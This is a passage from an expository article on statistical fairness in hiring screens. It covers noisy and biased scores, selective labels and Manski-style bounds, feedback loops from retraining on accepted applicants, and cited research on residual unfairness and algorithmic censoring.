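The average skill of those who pass is also a poor guide to whether the threshold hides skilled people. All three biases hide skilled people in group B, but this average is higher in group B than in group A under the fixed shift and lower under division and extra noise. Lu and Smits prove that when skill and noise follow independent bell curves, adding noise at a fixed cutoff lowers the average, except when a noise-free score would have passed more than about 80% of applicants. Few employers pass that many at the screening stage.

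### Unequal noise and equal pass rates

Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, studied what happens when two groups differ only in how noisy their scores are. An employer that ranks everyone by score and ignores group membership will select a larger share of the noisier group than of the other whenever it selects fewer than half of all applicants. Noise spreads scores out, so the noisier group has more very high and very low scores. If the employer selects more than half, the noisier group has the lower pass rate.

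Their main result is that requiring equal pass rates raises the average skill of the people selected, for any share selected other than exactly half. It does so even though it overrides the ranking, because the same score is weaker evidence of skill in the noisier group. In the extra-noise example, a score of 1.0 implies an expected skill of 0.64 in group A and only 0.31 in group B. If the employer raises group B's cutoff slightly and lowers group A's to keep the total number passing the same, it swaps group B applicants with an expected skill of about 0.31 for group A applicants with an expected skill of about 0.64.

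These swaps keep raising the average skill of those selected until expected skill is the same at both cutoffs. By then, the noisier group's pass rate is below the other group's. The pass rates become equal before that point, so equalising them captures some of the possible gain. In the example, with groups of equal size, equalising the pass rates raises this average from 0.84 to 0.86.

Larger differences in noise produce larger gains. The researchers also tested the idea on the marks of 384,977 candidates in an Indian university entrance exam, treating the marks as true quality and adding noise themselves. When women's marks had much more noise than men's and few candidates were selected, equal pass rates improved average quality by up to about 30%. When the noise was similar, equal pass rates lowered quality by about 2%, because more men than women had very high marks. Equal pass rates therefore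 improve quality only if the groups have similar skill or the difference in noise is large enough to outweigh the difference in skill.

Requiring equal pass rates does not help skilled applicants who fail because of noise in their scores. In the example, it raises group B's cutoff, which lowers the chance that a group B applicant of skill 2 passes from 74.8% to 70.0%.

In their later paper, Emelianov and colleagues consider an employer that knows how noisy the scores are and selects on expected skill instead of the raw score. If it interviews everyone with an expected skill of at least 0.64, group A's cutoff stays at 1.0 and group B's rises to 2.08. Group B's pass rate drops from 29.0% to 12.4%, and an applicant of skill 2 in that group now passes only 48% of the time. Although the employer is using its information as well as it can, group B, whose scores are noisier, is now selected too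 rarely instead of too often.

Knowing about a fixed shift is much more useful, since the employer can add the 0.5 back and treat the groups alike. Similarly, the college in Garg and colleagues' model cancels any known difference in averages, but only more information about each applicant can recover what noise has obscured. The college also knows each applicant's group, and the average and spread of the errors in each group. An employer with an ordinary résumé score usually does not know how large those errors tend to be.

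### Why later stages cannot bring them back

A biased score does less damage if the employer weighs it with other evidence than if the employer uses it to decide who may provide that evidence. In the original example, an applicant in group B with a skill of 2 scores 0.8 if noise lowers their score by another 0.7 points. If they would get 2.4 in an interview, an employer that interviewed everyone and averaged the two results would give them 1.6, well above the cutoff of 1.0. An employer that applies the cutoff first rejects them without an interview.

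Suppose interviews have no group bias and are as noisy as the score, but with independent noise. If the employer interviews everyone and requires the score and interview rating to average at least 1.0, applicants of skill 2 pass 97.0% of the time in group A and 92.1% in group B. The gap is 4.9 percentage points, compared with 16.1 for the screening score alone. Averaging halves the deduction to 0.25 and reduces the noise. This costs far more because the employer has to interview every applicant.

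A fair interview after the cutoff does not reduce the disadvantage the cutoff created. Applicants of skill 2 have a 74.8% chance of passing the cutoff in group B and a 90.9% chance in group A, a ratio of 0.82. If the interview then passes 90% of such applicants from either group, their overall chances are 67% and 82%, and the ratio is still 0.82. It would also be 0.82 if a perfect interview led to all of the remaining skill 2 applicants being hired.

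If the interview is biased too, the disadvantages compound. *Fair Pipelines* (2017) shows that, under certain assumptions, unequal chances for qualified people multiply from one stage to the next. Favouring group B at the interview could offset the earlier bias in the total number hired, but it would help only the members of group B who had already passed the screening.

Blum, Stangl and Vakilian (2022) illustrate the limits of such corrections in *Multi Stage Screening*. In their example, a cheap test passes half the unqualified people in each group. It passes every qualified person in group A but only 80% of those in group B. Even if the employer interviews everyone who passes, a qualified person in group B has only an 80% chance of an interview.

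The employer can equalise the chances by interviewing a random 80% of those who pass from group A. This makes group A worse off and still leaves out the qualified people in group B who failed. The employer can also interview everyone in group B, which includes those qualified people but adds many unqualified ones. Of the policies that equalise the chances, the first gives the highest share of interviews to qualified people, so an employer choosing among them on that share alone would interview no one from group B who failed.

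Changing who reaches the shortlist may also achieve little if the next stage uses the same criteria as the first. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) analyses a process in which an algorithm shortlists equal numbers of men and women and an unbiased manager hires from the list. When fewer women than men apply, equal numbers require a lower cutoff for women, so the shortlisted women have lower scores on average. A manager who judges by the same criteria as the algorithm will mostly pick men. If the manager's judgements are unrelated to the algorithm's, the shortlisted men and women are equally likely to get the job.

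Simulations with nearly 800,000 applications to eight technology firms supported this prediction. Equal shortlists did little to raise the share of women hired in jobs where the algorithm and the managers judged applicants similarly. The researchers instead propose shortlisting people whom managers are likely to overlook but who are still competitive by the managers' own criteria.

Interviewers who have read the same résumé as the software, or seen its score, may well share some of its errors. An interview is more likely to correct the score if the interviewer collects new evidence, such as a work sample, and does not know the score. Even then, it can correct the score only for applicants who passed the threshold.

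## Why the pipeline's records cannot reveal the missing skill

An employer that wants to count the skilled people its cutoff removed has a score for every applicant but performance records only for those it hired. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, formalised this difficulty for machine learning. In one of its examples, a judge who denies a defendant bail never learns whether the defendant would have returned for a hearing. The cases with known outcomes are therefore not a random sample of all cases. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions it is meant to improve.

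Researchers in other fields studied this problem earlier. Economists call it the selection problem, and Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, worked out what a researcher can still learn about a whole population when some members' outcomes are missing. Medical statisticians call a closely related problem verification bias. Estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy can be wrong if doctors confirm the disease only in patients they chose to examine further. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces verification bias to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes.

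In a later paper, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* (1992), Manski separates statistical problems from identification problems. More data fixes a statistical problem, such as an imprecise estimate from a small sample. An identification problem remains even with unlimited data, because the process that produces the data leaves out something the researcher needs. A screening cutoff creates an identification problem because the employer doesn't learn how skilled the rejected applicants are, however many people apply.

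### Two explanations for the same scores

In the running example, which used a cutoff of 1.0, we assumed that the groups were equally skilled and that the score was biased. An employer looking at real scores doesn't know whether either is true, and at least two explanations would fit group B's lower scores and pass rate.

In World 1, the groups are equally skilled, but the score includes a 0.5-point penalty for every member of group B. In World 2, the score has no such penalty, but the average skill of group B's applicants is 0.5 lower, perhaps because the employer's advertisements reached fewer of the group's strongest candidates. The noise is the same in both worlds, and "skilled" again means a skill of at least 1.

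| Group B | World 1: biased score | World 2: fair score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean skill of applicants | 0 | −0.5 |
| Mean score | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Pass rate | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Skilled people per 1,000 applicants | 159 | 67 |
| Skilled people the cutoff removes, per 1,000 | 80 | 20 |
| Mean skill of those who pass | 1.35 | 0.85 |

Group B's scores follow the same bell curve in both worlds, so anything the employer calculates from scores alone will be the same in both. But the employer should add 0.5 to group B's scores only in World 1. If it did so in World 2, the group B members it interviewed at the new cutoff would have an expected skill of 0.14, compared with 0.64 for group A.

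The employer could distinguish these two worlds with accurate performance records. If it hired everyone who passed and measured their skill correctly, it would find an average skill of 1.09 in group A and either 1.35 or 0.85 in group B, depending on the world.

In a possible World 3, the people who pass from group B are exactly those of World 1, with the same average of 1.35, but the cutoff rejects nobody from group B with a skill of 1 or more, whereas in World 1 it rejects 80 such people per 1,000. The scores and performance records would still match World 1's in every detail. To rule out World 3, the employer has to assume something about the shape of the skill distribution, for example that skill follows the same bell curve below the cutoff as above it.

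World 3 looks contrived because skill would have to drop abruptly at the cutoff. But Manski shows that assuming instead that skill changes gradually with the score is too weak to settle anything. This assumption implies that people who score 0.99 resemble people who score 1.0, but it doesn't limit how far skill may fall between 1.0 and 0.5. A stronger assumption, such as a straight-line relationship between skill and score across the whole range, does give an answer. The employer can use its data to discover an error in that line above the cutoff, but not an error that occurs only below it.

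In the 1970s and 1980s, many economists handled missing outcomes with a model that assumed straight-line relationships and bell-curve errors, which let them infer the unseen part of a population from the part they could see. Later work found that small departures from these assumptions could badly distort the estimates. Manski concluded that the model "trades one set of assumptions for another". An employer has particular reason to doubt the bell curve because applicants choose whether to apply. A group's applicants might combine a few specialists with many people who are applying for everything, which would give the distribution of their skill two humps.

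### When supervisors share the score's bias

So far we have assumed that the performance records are accurate. In practice they are mostly supervisors' ratings, and supervisors may underrate the same group that the score underrates.

Suppose that in World 1 supervisors also rate every member of group B 0.5 too low, while in World 2 they rate everyone correctly. For any member of group B, the employer's data then consist of:

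World 1: score = skill − 0.5 + noise, rating = skill − 0.5

World 2: score = skill + noise, rating = skill

In World 1, skill minus 0.5 follows a bell curve with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1. In World 2, skill itself follows that curve. The two worlds therefore produce the same scores, the same ratings and the same relationship between them. In both, the Group B applicants who pass receive an average rating of 0.85. No analysis of the scores and ratings can tell the worlds apart, even if the employer hires and rates every applicant. The same is true for a distribution of any shape, as long as World 2's skill distribution is World 1's shifted down by 0.5.

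It would be no coincidence for the two biases to be the same size, since a model trained on biased ratings inherits their bias.

A smaller bias in the ratings could mislead the employer in another way. If supervisors in World 1 underrated group B by 0.25, the group's passers would receive an average rating of 1.10, almost the same as group A's 1.09. The employer could easily conclude that its screen worked equally well for both groups, even though the screen was removing 80 skilled people per 1,000 applicants from group B.

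### The widest range the records allow

If the employer makes no assumption about the people it rejected, it can still work out the lowest and highest values that fit its data. Suppose it trusts its ratings and classes everyone it has assessed as qualified or not. For any group:

share qualified = (pass rate × share of passers who are qualified) + (rejection rate × share of rejected applicants who are qualified)

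The employer knows every quantity except the last, which must lie between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 gives the lower bound and setting it to 1 gives the upper bound. Manski derived these bounds for any outcome with a known minimum and maximum.

Suppose that 80% of group B's passers and 70% of group A's turn out to be qualified. These figures are close to what World 1 would produce if "qualified" meant a skill of at least 0.7. The calculation also assumes, generously, that the employer assesses everyone who passes.

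| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 21.2% | 11.5% |
| Share of passers who are qualified | 70% | 80% |
| Lowest possible share of the group qualified | 14.8% | 9.2% |
| Highest possible share of the group qualified | 93.6% | 97.7% |
| Width of the range, in percentage points | 78.8 | 88.5 |
| Range for the true positive rate | 15.8% to 100% | 9.4% to 100% |

For group B, the true positive rate could be anywhere from 9.4% (9.2 ÷ 97.7), if everybody below the cutoff was qualified, to 100% (9.2 ÷ 9.2), if nobody was. The data can't show whether the screen finds every qualified person in group B or misses nine out of ten.

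The width of each range equals the share of that group's applicants whom the employer rejected, so the employer knows least about the group it rejects at the highest rate. If it raised the cutoff to 2.0, only 2.3% of group B would pass, and the range for group B would be 97.7 percentage points wide.

Bounds of this kind can be useful when fewer outcomes are missing. Manski illustrates them with a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis that began in December 1985. Interviewers spoke to 106 men and found 64 of them again six months later. Of those 64, 21 had a home. The share of all 106 men with a home was therefore between 20%, if none of the missing 42 had one, and 59%, if all of them did. The interviewers also spoke to 31 women and found 14 of them again, 3 of whom had a home, so the share for women was between 10% and 65%.

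Hiring data have far more gaps. The company that Li and colleagues studied interviewed 5% of its applicants and hired about a tenth of those. Without further assumptions, the share of all applicants it would have hired after an interview could be anywhere from 0.5% to 95.5%. Job performance is even harder to estimate, because the company could observe it only for the people it hired.

Comparing groups adds to the uncertainty. In the example, group A's qualified share could be up to 84 percentage points higher than group B's or up to 83 points lower. When fewer than half of each group's applicants pass, the ranges of possible qualified shares always overlap, because each group's lower bound is at most its pass rate, which is below 50%, and its upper bound is at least its rejection rate, which is above 50%. An employer that rejects most applicants from both groups therefore cannot tell from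 its records alone which group has the larger qualified share.

Some other quantities are even less certain. Without a limit on how good or bad an applicant can be, a group's average skill has no bounds. Manski shows that the median, the skill of the middle applicant, has bounds only if the employer observes more than half the group. The skill of a group's best applicants has a lower bound but no upper bound. If every rejected member of group B were worse than everyone who passed, the best 5% of the group would be the best 43% of its passers. If some rejected members were better than the least skilled of those passers, the best 5% would be more skilled still.

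### Assumptions that narrow the range

The employer has to add assumptions to get a more useful answer. Francesca Molinari's review *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes Manski's approach as learning what one can under increasingly strong assumptions, so that readers can see how much each contributes.

A common assumption is that applicants with similar records have similar skill. If an employer interviewed only one of two applicants with the same recorded qualifications and experience, it uses that person's result to estimate the other's. Under this assumption, statisticians say that outcomes are missing at random, given the records. The employer can then give extra weight to interviewees who resemble the people it rejected. If it interviewed one in four applicants with a given background, it counts each interviewee's result four times.

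Li and colleagues used this method to estimate that 32% of a conventional prediction model's interview choices would have led to a hire, compared with 10% for the company's recruiters. The assumption is fairly believable in their study, because the recruiters saw largely the same résumé information as the researchers and did not meet applicants before deciding whom to interview. It is less believable where a recruiter has spoken to applicants by telephone or read a covering letter that the database does not hold, because applicants who look identical in the data may have looked quite different to the recruiter.

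Software that applies a hard cutoff to one recorded score uses no hidden information, but it never passes anyone who scores 0.9, so no interviewees can represent the applicants with that score. The method needs overlap, meaning that applicants of every kind have some chance of passing. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail under selective labels even when the data include everything the decision-maker knew. They suggest using cases on which experts decide consistently. That could help where the experts are reliable, but an automated cutoff decides consistently whether or not its score is biased.

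Human screening can create overlap when screeners' decisions vary. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) models the case in which some screeners are more lenient than others. An employer can also create overlap by advancing some applicants at random.

If the employer ignores the need for overlap and treats rejected applicants as similar to those who passed, it will wrongly conclude that 80% of everyone in group B and 70% of everyone in group A are qualified, as though the score contained no information about skill.

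A weaker assumption is that, within each group, the share of qualified people does not rise as the score falls. The share just above the cutoff is then an upper limit on the share below it. Suppose 65% of group B's applicants who score just over 1.0 are qualified, and 45% of group A's. Then at most 65% of group B's rejected applicants can be qualified, so the upper bound on the group's qualified share falls from 97.7% to 9.2% + 0.65 × 88.5% = 66.7%. Group A's upper bound falls from 93.6% to 50.3%. The lower bounds do not change, because the assumption would hold even if nobody below the cutoff were qualified.

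The assumption that skill rises with the score can fail. If a résumé parser drops veterans' years of military service, those who served longest may get the lowest scores, even though they could be the most skilled. The assumption can also fail when an employer combines groups that it should treat separately. In World 1, a member of group B who scores 0.5 has the same expected skill as a member of group A who scores 1.0. The employer can check whether skill rises with the score among people it has assessed, but it has to assume that the pattern holds below the cutoff.

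A third assumption is that the groups are equally qualified. Both groups' bounds then apply to the same number, the share of applicants who are qualified, so the employer can use the higher lower bound and the lower upper bound. Manski proves this for any characteristic that affects whether researchers observe an outcome but not the outcome itself. In the example, the shared range is 14.8% to 93.6%, hardly narrower than before. But it implies that at least 14.8% of group B's applicants are qualified, while only 9.2% are both qualified and above the cutoff. The screen must therefore have removed at least 56 qualified people per 1,000 group B applicants, and the group's true positive rate can be no higher than 62%.

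Much of the disagreement about screening tools probably stems from this assumption. Someone who believes the groups are equally qualified can read the employer's records as proof that the screen hides qualified people, while someone who believes World 2 can see no such proof in the same records. The records cannot show who is right, because the assumption concerns people the employer never assessed. Even if the groups are equally skilled in the population, the assumption could well be false for a particular vacancy, because advertising, referrals and pay affect who applies.

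### Filling in the missing outcomes

Instead of stating a range, an employer might measure fairness only among the people it accepted, or use a model to predict how the rejected applicants would have done. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) analyses both shortcuts.

Comparing true positive rates between groups can be useless when the data include only people who passed the screen. Every qualified person in those data passed, so the rate is 100% in each group and the gap between groups is always zero. Other fairness measures can vary among accepted people, but a gap of zero there does not imply a gap of zero among all applicants.

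For the second, Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the error in a group's estimated qualified share is the group's rejection rate multiplied by the model's average error on the people rejected. If a model understates the qualified share of rejected applicants by 10 percentage points in both groups, the estimate is 7.9 points too low for group A and 8.9 points too low for group B, which makes group B look slightly worse by comparison.

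The effect on the true positive rate can be much larger. Suppose 17% of the people rejected from group B are qualified, which makes the group's true positive rate 38%. If the model's estimate is 5%, the employer will calculate a rate of 68% and wrongly believe that its screen finds most of the group's qualified applicants. To correct the model, the employer would need to know its error among rejected applicants, which the employer cannot observe. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate that error from people whom earlier versions of the decision rule accepted, so their method also relies on every kind of applicant having had some chance of acceptance.

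### Judging a screening rule with outcomes missing

It might be enough for an employer to know whether some other rule would do better, even without an exact count of the skilled people it missed. That question matters legally in the United States, where a selection practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group can be unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory effect.

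In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) examine when data with missing outcomes can be used to evaluate decision rules. They describe each rule by its error in one group, its error in the other, and the difference between the groups in a measure of fairness. A rule is on the fairness-accuracy frontier if no alternative is at least as good on all three and better on at least one.

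Their first set of results holds whatever the reason outcomes are missing, even if a recruiter used information that the data omit. It covers only yes-or-no outcomes, such as qualified or not, and one measure each of error and unfairness. Error is the share of wrong decisions, with rejecting a qualified person counted the same as passing an unqualified one. Unfairness is the difference in pass rates. Pass rates do not depend on anyone's skill, so only the two error rates are uncertain.

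To test an existing rule, the researchers assume that its decision was correct wherever an outcome is missing. If an alternative still makes fewer errors in both groups, with no larger difference in pass rates between them, it would do so whatever the missing outcomes were. The paper shows how to find the alternative with the largest guaranteed improvement. If no alternative beats the rule under this favourable assumption, the data cannot rule out that the rule is on the frontier.

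For example, suppose a company is considering a cutoff that rejects all 100 applicants with a certain background. Recruiters have already assessed 70 of them and found 56 qualified. In the case most favorable to the cutoff, the other 30 are all unqualified. Rejecting all 100 would therefore be wrong at least 56 times, and passing them all would be wrong at most 44 times. If passing them also guarantees fewer errors within each group, and the difference in pass rates does not grow, passing them is a guaranteed improvement.

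The example works only because the recruiters had assessed most of these applicants. If they had assessed 20 and found every one qualified, the other 80 could all have been unqualified, and passing everyone might have meant 80 errors instead of 20. When the employer has rejected most applicants of a certain kind, the method cannot guarantee that passing them would reduce errors. It could still find other improvements, such as rejecting some people who currently pass and turn out to be unqualified. That might save the employer money, but it would not identify any skilled applicants the screen had rejected.

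The results also require the data to include both people who proved qualified and people who did not for every combination of recorded characteristics. Liu and colleagues exclude cases in which a category of applicants has no observed outcomes. A hard cutoff on recorded information creates such categories, so the guarantee does not cover an employer whose only data come from screening with a hard cutoff.

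The second set of results assumes that outcomes are missing at random given the recorded characteristics, and that applicants of every kind have some chance of being assessed. Under those conditions, the data determine the whole frontier for any measure of error or fairness. Liu and colleagues also provide a statistical test of whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. They warn that the missing-at-random assumption may fail if decisions drew on "soft information" such as interviews or free text. The paper does not yet apply either approach to real data, so there are no figures on how often the method would find a better rule in hiring. Software and empirical applications are in development.

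### When nobody in a group passes

In the extreme case, nobody from a group passes. This often happens with plain filters. An employer that rejects everyone with a long gap in their work history will never have performance records for such applicants. It can also happen by chance in small groups. With the cutoff at 2.0, the pass rate for group B is 2.3%, so if 30 people from the group apply for a vacancy, there is about a 50% chance that none of them will pass.

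If nobody in a group scores above the cutoff, the bounds on the share qualified run from 0% to 100%. The true positive rate is zero if anyone in the group is qualified, no matter how many qualified people the employer has missed. Assuming that higher scores never mean lower skill does not narrow the bounds, because the group has nobody above the cutoff whose skill could set a limit. Comparing similar applicants within the group does not help either, because the employer has assessed none of them.

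The employer can only rely on data from other groups. If it assumes that this group is as qualified as group A, the lower bound rises to 14.8%, and it turned away all of those qualified people. Alternatively, it could assume that a given score implies the same skill in both groups. If a filter rejected everyone in group B regardless of score, the employer might take group A's expected skill at a score of 1.0, which is 0.64, and apply it to members of group B with the same score. The correct figure would be 0.96 in World 1 and 0.46 in World 2, so the employer would underrate them in World 1 and overrate them in World 2. It would have no performance records from group B to show which error it was making.

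## How retraining on those who passed preserves the error

Employers and vendors retrain scoring models as new results arrive, and this corrects some errors. But the new results come only from people who passed, so retraining is much more likely to correct a prediction that is too high than one that is too low.

### One cycle of retraining

Suppose a company uses a model to predict each applicant's chance of succeeding in a job from their previous occupation, and hires only those whose predicted chance is at least 50%. Its past hires include five former teachers and five former estate agents. In truth, 60% of the teachers who apply would succeed, and 40% of the estate agents. By chance, two of the five teachers succeeded and three of the five estate agents did, so the model initially predicts 40% for teachers and 60% for estate agents.

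The next year the company scores its new applicants, rejects all the teachers and hires 50 estate agents, of whom 20 succeed. When it refits the model, the record for estate agents is 23 successes from 55 hires, or 42%, and the company stops hiring them. The record for teachers is still two out of five, or 40%, so the company rejects every teacher again the following year and the prediction stays the same.

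The high prediction led to hires, and their results showed that it was wrong. The low prediction led to no hires, so there were no results to correct it. More teachers with the low prediction would not help, because they would not be hired either. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) shows that updating a model only on the cases it accepts does not, in general, bring its error to zero, however long the process runs.

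Groups with few early hires run the greatest risk of falling below the cutoff by chance. If 60% of a group would succeed, there is a 32% chance that two or fewer of its first five hires succeed. With 50 early hires, the chance that fewer than half succeed is only about 6%. A group can also fall below the cutoff later through bad luck. The company then stops hiring from it, so it gets no new results that could raise the group's score.

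Human employers can preserve their errors in the same way. Lepage (2024), in *Experience-Based Discrimination*, models employers who are unsure how productive one group of workers is. Employers with good early experiences hire more of the group and discover any overestimate, while those with bad ones hire fewer and keep their low opinion. An experimental labour market supported the model's key predictions. Benson and Lepage (2025), in *Learning to Discriminate on the Job*, found a similar pattern in the records of a large US retailer. Managers who had bad early experiences with Black hires later hired substantially fewer Black workers, and the effect persisted.

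### When the error corrects itself

In the running example, the score deducts 0.5 from every member of group B, but 11.5% of the group still pass. Suppose the employer measures these people's skill accurately and retrains a model that can tell the groups apart. At any given score, group B's passers are on average 0.32 more skilled than group A's (64% of the 0.5 deduction), so the new model adds 0.32 to its predictions for group B. This lowers the group's cutoff from 1.0 to 0.5, which removes the whole deduction in a single round of retraining and raises the group's pass rate to 21.2%, the same as group A's.

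This works because skill rises with the score along the same straight line above and below the cutoff, an assumption the employer has to make. It also depends on supervisors rating skill accurately. If they underrate group B by 0.5, group B's passers are rated 0.18 lower than group A's passers with the same scores. Retraining then raises group B's cutoff to 1.28 and cuts its pass rate to 7.7%.

Retraining can even overcorrect. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, consider a manager who demands more of one group and relies partly on information missing from the data. Anyone the manager hires from that group must have unusually strong unrecorded qualities. A model trained on the hires' performance attributes those qualities to the whole group and rates its other applicants too high. The more biased the manager, the more the model favours the group, a result Rambachan and Roth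 call bias reversal.

Whether the reversal occurs depends on what the model is trained to predict. In the previous section's example, 80% of group B's passers and 70% of group A's were qualified. A model given only each applicant's group and trained on these results would favour group B. If the employer counted everyone it rejected as unqualified, only 9.2% of group B's applicants and 14.8% of group A's would count as qualified, and the model would favour group A. It would also favour group A if it were trained to predict who had passed, since the pass rates were 11.5% for group B and 21.2% for group A.

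Using a more general model, Rambachan and Roth also conclude that an algorithm inherits the bias if it predicts the human decision or if its training data label rejected people as failures. They cite several papers that describe predicting the human decision as common in automated hiring. Bias reversal also requires unbiased performance measures, so an employer that relies on supervisors' ratings cannot count on it.

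### Residual unfairness

An employer might instead adjust its model so that skilled people from each group have the same chance of passing. Kallus and Zhou (2018) showed in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* that if the model is adjusted using data on people whom earlier decisions let through, it can remain unfair to the full population.

In the running example, the original screen passed 72% of skilled applicants in group A and 50% in group B. Suppose the employer later makes the screen stricter and checks that the new version keeps 80% of the skilled people in each group who passed the old one. The groups look equally treated in the employer's records, but the check covers only people who passed the old screen. Of all skilled applicants, the new screen passes only 58% in group A (80% of 72%) and 40% in group B (80% of 50%).

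Kallus and Zhou call the cause a "disparate benefit of the doubt". Suppose a bank has approved creditworthy people with middling scores from one group, but only those with high scores from another. The second group's creditworthy members in the bank's data then have higher scores than its creditworthy applicants as a whole. A cutoff that appears to pass 80% of the group's creditworthy applicants will pass a smaller share of new ones. Under Kallus and Zhou's conditions, the group that lost from the earlier decisions loses again. The problem disappears if inclusion in the data depends on group membership alone. An employer that had assessed everyone in group A and a random half of group B would have less data on group B, but the data would still be representative.

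Kallus and Zhou ran their main empirical test on records of New York City's stop, question and frisk programme, in which police stopped people in public and sometimes searched them. They trained a model to predict who was carrying a weapon, then adjusted it so that, among people the police had stopped, it would wrongly target 11% of innocent people in each of five racial groups.

To estimate what would happen if the police applied the model to the whole city, they reweighted the records to match the population of each police precinct. The rate was still 11% for non-Hispanic White people, but it rose to 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people, 16% for people in the "other" category and 20% for White Hispanic people. These estimates assume that, within each precinct and racial group, the people police stopped resembled the other residents in their other recorded characteristics.

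An employer has the applications of the people it rejected, so it could reweight its records more directly than the researchers did. This doesn't work if the employer used a hard cutoff, because the scores of the applicants who passed and those who were rejected don't overlap.

### Twelve rounds of simulated retraining

In *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023) tested whether retraining alone could get a model to accept a group it had initially rejected. They use "censoring" to mean that a system keeps rejecting people with certain features and so never collects data on how they would have done.

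The simulations covered eight settings, described in terms of lending. In each setting, the initial training data excluded every successful member of one group. In each of the 12 rounds that followed, the system scored 100 new applicants and any earlier applicants who had reapplied, approved those with a predicted chance of success above 50%, added the results to its data and refitted the model.

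Across the eight settings, the system approved between 0% and 2.7% of the censored group, compared with between 33.5% and 65.5% when it started from representative data. Retraining alone did not close the gap in any setting, but it helped when combined with a safeguard such as approving a few rejected applicants at random.

Accuracy measured on the lender's own records was misleading. In the first setting, the censored system had an AUC of 0.795 among the people it approved, compared with 0.779 for the system that started from representative data. Among all applicants, the censored system's AUC was 0.671, while the other system's was 0.777. In all eight settings, the censored system looked more accurate on its own data but was less accurate overall, so a company choosing between the two on recorded performance would have picked the worse one.

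Removing every success from a group's data is an extreme starting point, so these results do not show how often censoring happens in practice. But Chien and colleagues show that milder faults can also cause it. In one example, 70% of a group would succeed, but the data record 40% of those successes as failures. The apparent success rate is then 42%, so a model with a 50% cutoff rejects everyone in the group. In another simulation, tightening the approval rule in only the first round led the system to reject a group in every later round. An employer that raises its cutoff for a year to save money might cause the same lasting rejection.

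### Estimating the outcomes nobody recorded

Valdrighi and colleagues also propose a way to keep the error in filled-in outcomes small while a system learns. Their method trains one model to decide whom to accept and another to predict how the rejected people would have done.

The method estimates the second model's error from previously accepted people, giving more weight to those who resemble the people it now rejects, and adds a margin for uncertainty. The margin is larger when accepted and rejected people differ more, and smaller when more people have been accepted. To guarantee that the true gap between groups is within a chosen tolerance, the employer needs the estimated gap and the largest error the predictions could add to each be at most half that tolerance. The conditions are stricter when the gap is in true positive rates. During training, the method also penalises rules that make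 accepted and rejected people too different, which makes it more likely to accept some riskier applicants.

The researchers tested the method in three simulations based partly on real data, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points. In the lending simulation, the method's average gap in true positive rates was 3 points. Four methods that learned only from accepted borrowers, among whom the gap is always zero, had gaps of 30 to 41 points among all applicants. Fairness reduced the lender's return. Starting from 1,000 units, the lender averaged 1,246 with the new method and about 1,625 to 1,630 with the other four.

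It did less well in simulations of bail decisions and school admissions. In the bail simulation, the average gap in accuracy was 5 points, compared with 6 to 13 for the same four methods. In the admissions simulation, where the aim was to make the groups equally qualified, the gap was 12 points and no method met the tolerance. Even a version of an existing method with access to every true outcome ended with a gap of 12 points.

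Besides overlap, the mathematical guarantee assumes that how people respond to decisions doesn't change over time. The method still worked with a mild lack of overlap. In the lending simulation, a version that always rejected anyone with less than a 25% chance of acceptance had a gap of only 5 points. The researchers did not test the method on hiring. Each method trained on 500,000 simulated steps, more than five times the number of applications that Li and colleagues' company received in over three years.

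### Applicants who stop applying

The analysis so far assumes that the same people apply whatever the employer does. In practice, people who expect rejection may not apply, and then the employer has neither a score nor a performance record for them. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls this a sampling feedback loop, in which low past admission rates may discourage a group from applying and so change the data for the next round.

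But screening does not always discourage applicants. *The Gatekeeper Effect* (Koren, 2023) models a candidate who has some idea of how well she suits a job. If she applies, a gatekeeper, such as a recruiter or a piece of software, decides whether she may take a test that costs her time and money. In Koren's numerical example, the job is worth 1 to a well-suited candidate and 0.5 to a poorly suited one, and the test costs 0.4. Well-suited candidates always pass the test, and poorly suited ones pass 60% of the time.

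Without a gatekeeper, applying is worthwhile if the candidate thinks there is at least a 14% chance that she is well suited. With a gatekeeper that is right 75% of the time, it is worthwhile if she thinks the chance is at least about 5%. If she is a poor fit, the gatekeeper will probably reject her before she pays for the test, so she has less to lose by applying.

When Koren adds a second candidate whom the gatekeeper judges more accurately, the first becomes more hesitant to apply, provided that the rival is likely enough to suit the job. She hesitates because the gatekeeper protects her less from a wasted test and because her rival is more likely to apply. Koren argues that the gap in accuracy will then widen over time.

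In this model, candidates put in effort only after they pass the gatekeeper. Many real applicants have to fill in long forms or record video interviews first, and a biased cutoff can then deter people directly. In the running example, applicants of skill 1 pass 50.0% of the time in group A and 25.2% in group B. If applying takes effort equal to 30% of the value of passing, it is worthwhile for those in group A but not for those in group B.

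Koren's paper contains no field data. Field experiments elsewhere suggest that how an employer recruits affects who applies, but they do not show that automated screening deters people. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, ran two experiments on recruitment in the technology sector. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Might AI boost gender diversity?* (2023), telling applicants that AI would assess them narrowed the gap between men and women in completing applications. Survey answers suggested that women expected less bias from AI than from human evaluators. This supports the idea that the treatment people expect affects whether they apply, but here the use of AI encouraged the group that expected unfair treatment from people.

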